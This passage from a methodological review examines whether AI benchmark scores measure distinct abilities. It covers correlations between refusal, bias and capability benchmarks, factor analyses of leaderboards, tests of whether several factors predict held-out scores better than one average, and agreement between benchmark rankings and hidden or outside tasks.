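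Shared methods can also make benchmarks agree. Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately. On average, the correlation between a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between two gender scores from different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias were distinct traits, the two gender scores should have correlated more. The benchmark's design affected the ranking far more than whether the score was for gender or race.

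*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models' attitudes to risk, measured with surveys, written dilemmas and lotteries. Measures of the same type correlated positively, surveys and dilemmas correlated less with each other, and lotteries correlated with neither. All the measures were meant to capture risk preferences, so the type of test mattered more than the shared label.

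Desai and colleagues then compared the influence of format and concept across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept label and whether it shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text matched to a reference answer, and free text graded by a language-model judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into two, judge-scored and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero (−0.058).

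This second result is less informative than it looks, because format and concept almost coincide. The final list has 20 benchmarks with these three labels. A judge scores nine of them, and all nine are refusal benchmarks. The only other refusal benchmark is SGBench-mcq, which uses multiple choice. The 20 benchmarks form 190 pairs:

| | Both judge-scored or neither | Only one judge-scored |
|---|---|---|
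| Same label | 65 | 9 |
| Different labels | 26 | 90 |

Only the 35 pairs in the top right and bottom left can separate the effects of format and concept. Of these, 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and those would correlate well anyway because capability labels barely distinguish one benchmark from another. The other 19 all involve SGBench-mcq. The claim that the judge matters more than the concept therefore depends heavily on this one refusal benchmark, which ranks models much as other multiple-choice benchmarks do. Recognising a safe answer in a list may also be a different ability from refusing a harmful request.

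The p-values for the regression also need caution. They come from a partial Mantel test, which repeatedly shuffles the benchmarks to estimate how often chance would produce an equally strong relationship. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) showed that this test is not valid when both variables have internal structure, such as neighbouring places having similar values. Benchmarks built from the same dataset could cause a similar problem.

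Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different judge, and none of their main results changed by more than 0.06. The quirks of one judge are therefore unlikely to explain the findings, but rescoring with another judge cannot reveal a bias that language-model judges share. A better test would score the same refusal answers both with a judge and by a fixed rule. The benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used suggest that the scoring method might matter. AdvBench, a refusal benchmark scored by matching phrases, grouped with the only other phrase-matching benchmark rather than with the refusal benchmarks scored by a judge.

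### Whether the findings carry over to agents

All 56 benchmarks consist of single-turn tasks, in which a model receives one prompt and gives one answer. Desai and colleagues left out longer tasks to save computing time, so applying their findings to agents is an inference.

*PACE* (2026) points out that agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench require planning, writing code and checking work, abilities that cheaper single-turn benchmarks also measure. If both kinds of score depend on the same abilities, capability labels may discriminate just as poorly among agent benchmarks.

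However, rankings change between the two settings. *AgentVQA* (2026) reports that its benchmark of visual understanding for agents had rank correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general benchmarks. Its spatial planning tasks correlated 0.895 with a matching interactive benchmark across 12 models. The general benchmarks were samples of 150 to 250 questions, so noise may explain part of the difference. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks seems to extend to agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that four agent safety benchmarks ranked 12 models in essentially unrelated orders.

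Model age is less of a concern. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The gap in convergence between capability and safety labels grew from 0.21 in the earlier group to 0.38 in the later one.

Agent leaderboards are especially prone to overlap between concept and format. Procedure-Aware Evaluation, for example, scores utility with a database check and most of integrity with a language-model judge. Grouping these scores by label could produce two separate clusters even if the only real difference were the scoring method.

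## Counting the factors in a table of scores

Comparing benchmarks by label tests only the groupings that someone has already named. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between benchmarks and looks for a few unobserved factors that could account for them. Most researchers who have applied it to language-model scores have found one dominant general factor. They disagree about how many other factors there are, and a general factor may not be a single ability.

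### From correlations to factors

Analysts first rescale each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The common-factor model then describes each score as a sum:

standardised score = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + … + specific part

A benchmark's specific part is whatever it does not share with the others, including noise. The model assumes that specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the factors, so correlations between benchmarks can only come from the factors. In matrix form, R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where R holds the correlations between benchmarks, Λ the loadings, Φ the correlations between factors and Ψ the variances of the specific parts. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce R.

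Eigenvalues help show how many factors are needed. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the standardised scores can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

If twelve benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.79, the average on the leaderboard that Zhu analysed, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, or 81% of the total variance of 12. The other eleven eigenvalues would be 0.21 each. Zhu's actual first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4%.

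These weighted sums are called principal components, and some researchers report them instead of factors. A component summarises all the variance in the scores, including the variance specific to each benchmark, whereas a factor covers only the variance they share. In the example, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance and a single factor for 79%, so the choice hardly matters. But if four benchmarks correlated at only 0.30, the first component would account for 47.5% and a single factor for 30%.

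With two or more factors, different sets of loadings can fit equally well. The earlier example had two benchmarks of task success and two of rule-keeping, with a correlation of 0.74 within each pair and 0.49 across pairs. Both sets of loadings below reproduce those correlations.

| Benchmarks | Unrotated factor 1 | Unrotated factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both success benchmarks | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
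| Both rule-keeping benchmarks | 0.78 | −0.35 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

The unrotated version has a general factor and a second factor that contrasts success with rule-keeping. The rotated version has one factor for success and one for rule-keeping, which correlate at 0.66. Analysts usually rotate factors to make them easier to interpret. This rotation is oblique, meaning that it allows the factors to correlate. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so we cannot tell from the scores which description is right.

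### How many factors to keep

The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor below that accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. However, random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1, so parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the real table with many random tables of the same size. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the matching eigenvalue in the random tables. For 96 models and 12 benchmarks, Zhu found thresholds of 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second.

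Both rules can miss a factor that correlates strongly with another. The eigenvalues in the four-benchmark example are 2.72, 0.76, 0.26 and 0.26, so the Kaiser rule would keep only one factor even though success and rule-keeping are distinct. Parallel analysis has a similar weakness because random tables have no dominant first factor, which leaves more variance for the second. In Zhu's data, the eleven eigenvalues after the first sum to only 2.47, and a second factor would have needed 64% of that to pass the threshold.

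Suppose that four agentic benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.85, and so do eight academic ones. Parallel analysis finds a second factor only if the second eigenvalue passes 1.57, which requires the correlation between benchmarks in different groups to be below about 0.58. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between the underlying abilities. If the abilities correlated at 0.75, parallel analysis would treat them as one.

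### One factor or three on Zhu's leaderboard

Of the leaderboard's 548 model configurations, Zhu kept those with scores on at least eight benchmarks, but the structural tests use only the 96 with complete scores. Zhu calls the four benchmarks of professional or agentic work "economic". Under the analysis plan, they would count as distinct only if parallel analysis kept a factor on which all four loaded at least 0.40 and more strongly than on any other factor.

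Parallel analysis kept only one factor for the economic benchmarks because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. It also kept only one after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date. The Bayesian information criterion, another common method, weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. It favoured four factors on the same data.

The test could easily have missed a second ability closely related to the first, but the correlations also show little sign of one. The economic benchmarks correlate almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

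Zhu also forced the software to extract three factors from the date-adjusted scores. The table gives the loadings, with the economic benchmarks first.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Paid professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Command-line tasks | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| τ³-Banking | Banking workflows | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
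| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Harder command-line tasks | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for false answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
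| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

(With correlated factors, a loading is a regression weight and can exceed 1.)

All four economic benchmarks load mainly on the first factor, as do Terminal-Bench Hard, which the original plan had classed as economic, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Two of the three highest loadings come from versions of Terminal-Bench, so the factor may partly reflect similarities among the tasks in that suite. The loading for AA-Omniscience does not fit the interpretation that the factor measures skill at agentic work.

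The loadings are also imprecise. The 95% interval for τ²-Bench runs from 0.10 to 0.78, and the one for GDPval from 0.44 to 0.99. The first and second factors each correlate strongly with the third (0.67 and 0.72). Zhu treats the three-factor pattern as a hypothesis to test on a new set of scores. Zhu also tested a separate question, whether several factors predict unseen scores better than one index.

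### Release date and model size

Newer models tend to do better on everything, which by itself makes benchmarks correlate. Analysts can remove this effect with a partial correlation:

adjusted correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and each correlates with release date at 0.60, their correlation after adjusting for release date is (0.79 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.67, so most of the relationship would remain.

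On Zhu's leaderboard, release date explained about half the variation in scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu removed the linear effect of release date from each benchmark's scores and reran the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that the plan required. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the result is compatible with no change or a large drop.

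The result also depends on which models are included. With one row for each of 89 base models, the drop was 24.1 points. Among 58 models with known training compute, it was 16.5 points, or 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute. Zhu also chose the 15-point threshold after misreading a result in Kearns's thesis, so the threshold has a weak basis.

The first factor's share of common variance is a fragile measure. A one-factor solution would put this share at 100% by definition, so Zhu calculated it from a forced three-factor solution. Before date adjustment, the squared loadings on the three factors summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, giving the first factor a share of 74.5%. But 2.34 is much larger than the second eigenvalue, 0.91, which is possible only because the first factor does not lie in the direction of greatest shared variance. If it did, its share would have been above 80%. Zhu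 notes that the scores only weakly determine the first factor's direction. Using rank correlations instead of ordinary ones raised the share to 94.5%.

Removing the effect of release date can also remove real differences in ability, because newer models usually have better training data and methods. The adjusted figures describe how models differ from what one would expect for their release date, which is useful to a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time.

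Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations were equal, that drop would reduce the first eigenvalue's share of the variance from about 66% to 51%. Size therefore seems to account for part of the general factor, but much shared variation remains. Some of that may still reflect scale, because developers can train models with the same number of parameters on very different amounts of data.

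Kearns argues that the statistical model should include model size rather than just remove its effect. In his structured capabilities model, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This fitted better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and no single factor dominated. Zhu could not use this approach because developers have not published the sizes of most leading models.

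### Why studies find different numbers of factors

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, with loadings from 0.77 to 0.94. This agrees closely with Zhu's result but does not independently confirm it, because both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis and seven of the ten benchmarks also appear in Zhu's set in some version.

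Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores from technical reports and other published sources and, using principal components analysis, also found a single factor. Other researchers found more than one.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
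| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance | 8 |

The number of factors rises with the number of tests. This is partly unavoidable, because detecting a factor usually requires at least two or three tests. Larger collections also tend to cover more kinds of task.

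The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would have more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so the Kaiser rule is especially likely to keep noise in a study that size. Some of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found may therefore not reappear in new data. The studies also cover different models, and a sample that includes both very weak and very strong ones tends to produce higher correlations and a larger general factor.

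A single factor kept under these rules may not explain all the correlations. Exploratory factor analysis, the kind described so far, lets every benchmark load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the structure in advance and checks how well it reproduces the data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) used this method to fit a single factor to the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks from an older leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

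The loadings were high, from 0.65 to 1.00, but the model fitted poorly. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit that adjusts for the model's complexity, was 0.304, whereas Federiakin treats values below 0.08 as acceptable. Another measure of misfit, based on the gaps between observed and predicted correlations, was only 0.054. The single factor therefore reproduced most correlations quite well but did not reproduce some important ones well.

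After allowing for the general factor, two pairs of benchmarks still had notable correlations. MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, correlated at 0.40 with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Federiakin suggests that this is because MMLU includes mathematical questions. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, correlated at −0.56 with TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. Models that are good at choosing the most natural continuation of a sentence may be more likely to repeat what people commonly say.

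A single factor was a better fit for a newer set of six benchmarks, run on 1,543 models. The misfit was 0.092 after correcting for guessing, and allowing four extra correlations between pairs of benchmarks reduced it to 0.052. Federiakin concludes that there is a general factor plus smaller correlations between particular benchmarks. He added these correlations one at a time to improve the fit, so they need testing on other models.

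### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor strengthened as companies trained ever larger models, then weakened as they began to specialise. He grouped models into four periods and calculated the share of variance that the first principal component explained on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of variance explained by the first component |
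|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

With so few models, the fall from 92% to 80% could easily be chance. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73. For a single pair of benchmarks with these correlations, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.98 in the earlier period and from −0.05 to 0.96 in the later one. Averaging over six pairs narrows the interval, but by less than it would if each pair's correlation came from different models.

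The last period provides even less evidence. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88, which he calls suggestive of a second factor, though he adds that four models are too few for parallel analysis. His eigenvalues for these periods are slightly inflated. They should add up to four, the number of benchmarks, and rescaling them to do so lowers the second to about 1.41. Four models can produce at most three non-zero eigenvalues, so even random numbers would often give a second one above 1.

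A narrower range of ability could also make the general factor appear weaker. Suppose that general ability contributes a variance of 0.8 to each of four benchmarks and specific abilities contribute 0.2. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.80, and the first component explains 85% of the variance. If a later group of models is half as spread out in general ability, its contribution falls to 0.2. The correlation drops to 0.50 and the first component's share of the variance to 62.5%, even though general ability affects each benchmark as before.

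Something like this may have happened in Krakauer's data. On a set of five benchmarks, models' average score rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third. Models' scores can differ less as they approach 100%. Krakauer recognises that such saturation makes a benchmark useless for factor analysis, but he attributes the decline to real differences in how companies built their models. Testing this would require harder benchmarks and more models from each period.

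Analyses of all the models together show a strong general factor. When Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark analysis in order of release, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. On the five-benchmark set, its share was 90% across the 19 models with complete scores, and 77% after he removed the trend over time.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by removing the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in some skills at the expense of others. However, removing a principal component produces negative correlations even when there are no trade-offs. If five benchmarks all correlate equally with one another, the remaining correlations are −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Removing a common factor instead would leave correlations of zero.

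Some individual correlations are far enough from −0.25 to be interesting. The correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, 0.53 between school mathematics and coding, and −0.80 between school mathematics and graduate science. These might reflect two groups of related skills, but with only 19 models, this is a possibility to test in further work.

### From a general factor to a single ability

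A general factor is a pattern in the correlations between scores. A single underlying ability in the models could produce this pattern, but so could several other causes.

One possible explanation for a general factor is that all the skills improve over time. Suppose twelve skills are otherwise unrelated, and release date explains half the variation in each. Every pair would correlate at 0.50, and the first component would explain 54% of the variance. This probably doesn't fully explain Zhu's general factor, because parallel analysis still kept one factor after adjustment for release date. But the adjustment removed only a straight-line effect, so it may have left some of the trend behind.

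Another explanation is that the skills strengthen one another. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this for human intelligence in 2006 and called it mutualism. In a simplified version, each of twelve skills starts at its own level, unrelated to the others, and gains 0.0765 points for every point in each of the other eleven. Once the levels stop changing, every pair of skills correlates at 0.79. The correlations, eigenvalues and loadings are the same as in the first example in this section, even though this model includes no general ability.

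The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested a third explanation in 1916, in which each test draws on many small, independent abilities and different tests share some of them. If each benchmark drew on a random 79% of a large pool of equally important abilities, the benchmarks would again correlate at 0.79. Language model benchmarks could correlate for a similar reason if many of them require models to read long instructions, do arithmetic and format answers correctly.

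Factor analysis cannot distinguish mutualism or Thomson's account from a single general ability, but experiments might. Developers could train a model on one narrow skill and test it on others. Mutualism predicts that the other skills will improve too. In Thomson's account, only benchmarks that use the trained abilities should improve. If a single general ability explains the scores, other skills should improve little unless the training also raised that ability. The results would be hard to interpret if the training data included material relevant to several benchmarks.

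Parallel analysis also treats every row of a table as an independent case, but models from the same company often share training data, code and methods. Of the 39 models in Krakauer's full table, 21 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. In an extreme case, if 96 configurations were twelve families of eight nearly identical models, they would provide little more information than twelve models. Thresholds based on 96 independent cases would then be too low, and the intervals would be too narrow.

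Zhu partly addressed this by keeping one configuration for each base model, and the general factor remained dominant. But different base models from one company are still related. A stronger check would leave out one company at a time or resample whole companies instead of individual models.

The choice of benchmarks also limits what factor analysis can find. Haznitrama and colleagues built the NeuroCognition benchmark from three tests that psychologists use with people. Across ten models, its overall score correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, in which models complete patterns in images, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, this second estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Still, the image task may measure an ability that the standard benchmarks do not.

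Finding one factor in these scores is also no evidence that integrity and efficiency are part of the same trait as ability, because none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures cost or reports rule-keeping separately. τ-bench includes company policies in its tasks but combines compliance and task success in one score. AA-Omniscience penalises false answers, but its score also depends on how much a model knows.

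Adding a single integrity score would not show whether integrity is a separate factor. Even if the score were unrelated to the twelve ability benchmarks, it would add an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which both retention rules would discard. Two integrity measures that correlated at 0.79 would produce an eigenvalue of 1.79, close to the threshold for a leaderboard of 96 models. Three such measures would produce an eigenvalue of 2.58, clearly above the threshold. But if those three also correlated at 0.50 with the ability benchmarks, the second eigenvalue would fall to about 1.48, and parallel analysis would again keep only one factor.

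## Testing whether several factors predict better than one index

Knowing how many factors underlie benchmark scores doesn't tell us whether an agent's scores on those factors predict more than its average score does. Psychologists call the predictive value that a measure adds to existing ones its incremental validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses this idea to examine whether tests of common sense add information beyond indicators of general capability. An additional factor has incremental validity if it improves predictions of scores that were not used to estimate it. The scores must be separate because an extra factor almost always improves the fit to the scores used to estimate it, even when it captures only noise.

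### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Zhu ran this test on the 96 model configurations with complete scores. For GDPval, the benchmark of paid professional tasks, the steps are:

1. Remove the GDPval scores, leaving eleven benchmarks.
2. Divide the models into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Using only the other four groups, standardise the scores and estimate three factors.
4. Use the weights from step 3 to calculate factor scores for every model, including those set aside.
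5. On the four groups, fit a regression that predicts GDPval from the factor scores, choosing its settings by a further five-way split within those groups.
6. Predict GDPval for the models set aside and record the squared errors.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until each group has had its turn.

The procedure is then repeated with other predictors, such as a plain average of the eleven benchmarks, and with other benchmarks as the target.

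Estimating the factors once from all 96 models would let the models set aside help to determine the weights used in their own predictions, even though the GDPval scores are not among the eleven. A new model would not have that advantage. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) cites a study of gene data in which first running a principal components analysis on the whole dataset made predictions look too accurate. In this test, the mistake would favour the factors, because a plain average has no weights to estimate.

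The table gives the results for the four economic benchmarks, using the best learning method for each set of predictors. The typical error is in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores.

| Predictors | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 45.9% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 77.1% |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 11.0% |
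| Three factors | 0.433 | 80.8% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 80.0% |

Predicting with three factors instead of the average reduces the squared error, in standardized units, by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, this would reduce the typical error from 7.1 to 6.5 points. Keeping only one configuration of each base model gives almost the same gain, 0.038.

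Three of the four benchmarks show a clear gain: 0.026 for GDPval, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench v2.1 and 0.056 for τ³-Banking. For τ²-Bench, the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.086, which includes zero. But its estimated gain of 0.038 is about average, so τ²-Bench may differ from the others only in how precisely the test measured the gain.

### Which single index the factors beat

Zhu's paper describes the single index as the first factor in one passage, but its results table and its formula for the gain use the plain average. The average must be the baseline, because going from 77.1% to 80.8% of variance explained is a gain of 0.037, whereas the gain over the first factor would be about 0.70.

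The first factor's poor result is surprising on a leaderboard with such a strong general factor. The factor also predicts badly for the models used to fit the regression, with an error of 0.933, so the cause is not a failure to generalise to new models. The likely cause is how Zhu calculated the factor scores. The three factors correlate strongly, but the weights in the prediction test omit those correlations (they are R⁻¹Λ instead of R⁻¹ΛΦ). This removes from each factor score much of what the factor shares with the other two, and that shared part contains most of the general ability.

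Removing the overlap between two correlated factors can greatly reduce how much variance each one explains. Suppose two factors correlate at 0.7 and a benchmark score is their sum. The first factor explains 85% of the variance in that score, but only 15% after we subtract 0.7 times the second factor from it. This drop occurs only when one adjusted score is used alone, because a regression on both can still recover the general ability by combining them. The 11.0% is therefore not evidence against a general factor.

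The same adjustment may help to explain why the result reverses with other learning methods. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, which adds up weighted predictors and keeps the weights small. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups at thresholds. With these methods, replacing the average with three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Trees need many splits to approximate a weighted sum that a regression can learn easily, and each fit had only about 77 models to learn from.

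The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given only the average, so their reversal is weak evidence that one dimension is enough. The reversal still makes the finding less secure, because the analysis plan had not specified which learning method would decide the question.

A plain average is also not the best possible single index. A score from a one-factor analysis would give more weight to the more informative benchmarks. Zhu tested two, three, four and five factors, which improved on the average by 0.021, 0.037, 0.058 and 0.059 respectively, but did not report a score from a one-factor solution.

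In the real data, an average of eleven benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the twelfth. It would explain the same amount if all twelve correlated with each other at 0.79, and a perfect measure of the general factor would then explain 79%. By this rough estimate, measuring a single factor better, through better weighting, might account for about half the gain from three factors, but probably not all of it. Five factors explained 83%.

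### How the factor count can stay at one

Parallel analysis kept only one factor on the same scores. The two results are compatible because a factor must explain a lot of shared variance to pass parallel analysis, while even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear.

The earlier example had four agentic and eight academic benchmarks, with correlations of 0.85 within each group. Suppose that benchmarks from different groups correlate at 0.70. Parallel analysis would keep one factor, and the first two eigenvalues (9.56 and 0.94) would be very close to those on the real leaderboard. But the average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain 68% of the variance in an agentic benchmark, and separate agentic and academic averages would together explain 81%. The gain on the real leaderboard was much smaller, so the real scores probably do not divide as clearly into agentic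 and academic groups.

Zhu's results support the claims that one index captures most of the differences between models and that the separate benchmark scores contain some further information. They do not show that the economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. The average gain was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks (0.048), so the extra structure is not specific to economic work.

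The test also does not show that an economic benchmark adds information to the leaderboard, because a benchmark that the others predict well is closer to redundant. The predictors also included benchmarks closely related to the target, such as Terminal-Bench Hard when the target was Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu notes that a sharper test would withhold all four economic benchmarks at once.

Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both the factor analysis and the prediction test. A benchmark that fails both would usually be measuring the general progress of models over time. But a benchmark of something entirely new could also fail both, because no other benchmark would share a factor with it and existing scores could not predict its results. Such a benchmark needs a criterion from outside the leaderboard.

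A small number of factors also predicts scores best across larger sets of benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two factors predicted held-out scores most accurately. The paper's own prediction method had a median error of 4.6 points.

Two factors still leave out information that could improve predictions. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) predicted each system's accuracy on a benchmark from two factors fitted to its other scores. Adding a language model's estimate of that accuracy cut the squared error by 42% (90% interval 29% to 52%). The language model could have used many kinds of knowledge about AI systems, so this improvement does not identify a third ability.

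### Agreement with outside benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard by average accuracy and by the pooled model effect from their variance analysis, which estimates the part of a model's performance that persists across tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. They then compared both rankings with results on benchmarks from outside the leaderboard. The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the ranking on the outside benchmark.

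| Outside benchmark | Models | Average accuracy | Pooled model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (using software tools) | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Mean | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

The leaderboard includes smaller or earlier versions of SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench. Hardy and colleagues removed the related benchmark and recalculated both rankings before each of those comparisons.

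The pooled effect agreed better with all four benchmarks than average accuracy did, but the samples are very small. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The six models on τ²-bench form 15 pairs. The pooled effect ordered 14 of them correctly and average accuracy ordered 10, so the largest difference in the table comes from four pairs. On each benchmark with seven models, the difference comes from three pairs out of 21.

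The 95% intervals for all four differences include zero, although removing any single model never reversed a result. An analysis that combined 52 observations gave 0.632 for the pooled effect and 0.430 for average accuracy. The evidence favours the pooled effect, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

Part of that advantage may come from gaps in the leaderboard. Only nine of the 54 models have scores on every benchmark, so a model's average depends partly on which benchmarks and scaffolds its testers used. The pooled effect adjusts for this. Because the comparison is between two single indices, it cannot show whether several factors would predict better. Researchers could test that by adding a coding factor, for example, and checking whether it improved predictions of SWE-bench Verified.

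### Agreement between public and hidden tasks

A competition on industrial maintenance provides another kind of outside test. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses this contest, in which agents answered questions about equipment such as chillers. Teams changed the prompts that produce a plan in the planning track and the code that carries it out in the execution track. Every agent used the same language model, Llama 3 70B.

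Although 149 teams registered, far fewer produced usable entries. The organisers took each team's best entry from the 11-task public leaderboard and tested it on 11 hidden tasks. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for 20 planning entries and −0.13 for 13 execution entries.

Thirteen entries are too few to establish Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. The 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which rules out strong agreement but not moderate. For planning, the usual interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.87, so there is some agreement, but its strength is uncertain.

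The design also made high correlations hard to achieve. Each task was worth about 9 points, and the 13 execution entries had only five different public scores. If a team had an even chance of completing each task, the standard error of its score would be about 15 points. Selecting the best of up to 50 attempts favours lucky ones. Because every agent used the same model, real differences between entries were probably smaller than on a leaderboard that compares models.

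A large change in the tasks is a less likely explanation. Patel and colleagues say the hidden tasks come from unseen classes of equipment, but their published lists pair each hidden task with a similar public one, often about the same chiller. For example, one public task was to report a machine's events in June 2020, and the matching hidden task covered the first week of that month.

Small samples are also a problem for correlations between different benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 from Exgentic, a framework for testing general-purpose agents, between six benchmarks of work such as coding, customer service and research. Exgentic's own account, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, lists five agent designs and five models, so there are at most 25 combinations.

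Chance could produce most of the spread in the correlations, which range from 0.32 to 0.85, so the spread is weak evidence that some benchmarks measure much the same thing and others do not. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.65, about 95% of estimates from 25 independent agents would fall between 0.34 and 0.83. The combinations also share models and designs, which makes the estimates even less certain.

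Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between ranks on a benchmark and ranks on new tasks. They suggest testing it with held-out tasks, different types of equipment, and reworded or distracting questions. But a correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't be used to order the agents within it. Their formula for scoring individual agents subtracts penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results from the average score. They have not yet chosen the penalties' weights or tested the formula.

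### Predicting results in real use

None of these studies compares benchmark scores with what happened when people used the agents for real work. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on outcomes such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many false alarms it raises. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that developers and researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the results people expect in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

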